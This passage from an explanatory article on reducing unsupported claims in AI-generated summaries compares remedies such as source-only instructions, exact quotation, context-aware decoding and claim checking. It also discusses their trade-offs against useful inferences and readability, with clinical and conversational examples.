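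When little of the text passes, the system can withhold the summary. Users lose less from this in a search engine than in a chatbot, because they still get a list of pages. But withholding also removes correct answers, as it did when Kalai and colleagues held back answers that changed between attempts.

### Matching remedies to causes

The table matches each remedy to the causes it is likely to affect. Some entries are based on the experiments above, and others are inferences from how the remedies work.

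| Remedy | Can reduce | Likely to miss or worsen | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use only the source | Additions from stored knowledge | Details from a page about another subject | May suppress useful disclaimers |
| Instruction to keep qualifiers | Overgeneralisation and lost hedges | Additions from stored knowledge | Longer sentences |
| Exact quotations | Misquotation and changed wording | Quotations about another subject | Less fluent text |
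| Context-aware decoding | Stock phrases and typical details | Strengthens misleading hints and details from irrelevant pages | About twice the computation |
| Training for faithfulness | The habit of adding details | Errors that the training data or checker also contains | Copying, short answers or too few refusals |
| Checking each page's subject | Claims transferred from another company | Inferences and lost qualifiers | Loss of pages that use another name |
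| Checking and deleting claims | Errors from any cause, if the checker notices them | Common-sense inferences and confused names | Loss of supported claims |
| Withholding the summary | Answers to leading questions that no page addresses | Errors on subjects with many relevant pages | Fewer answers |

Remedies for unsupported claims that come from stored knowledge can conflict with remedies for those that come from irrelevant pages. Making a model rely more on its input does harm unless the input is about the right subject. A search system should therefore check the subject of each page before using context-aware decoding.

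### Inference and readability

Strict rules also remove inferences that readers want. *AgenticSum*'s checking prompt accepts a clinical statement only if the record states it explicitly and unambiguously, and rejects anything that needs inference or medical knowledge. This would prevent a summary from turning a conversation about blood sugar into a diagnosis of diabetes. But if a record contained two blood tests showing a clear decline in kidney function, the rule would also reject the sentence "kidney function declined", which the next doctor would probably want to read. The summary could give both results instead, but the doctor would then have to interpret them.

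Copying has a similar drawback. Pham and colleagues cite research in which search engines with more precise citations copied more from their sources, and users found their answers less useful. In their own experiments, two judging models compared whole answers from before and after training. Answers from models trained with a penalty for copying won only 35% and 31% of these comparisons, counting ties as half a win. Answers from models trained with the alternative reward did about as well as the originals, so greater faithfulness doesn't have to make answers worse.

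Some unsupported inferences are easy to leave out. "Greg and Betsy discuss who can collect Johnny from kindergarten" is about as readable as a sentence that calls Johnny their son. If the relationship matters to the reader, the summary can say "apparently their son", which marks the inference. This works only if a model that later shortens the summary keeps the word "apparently".
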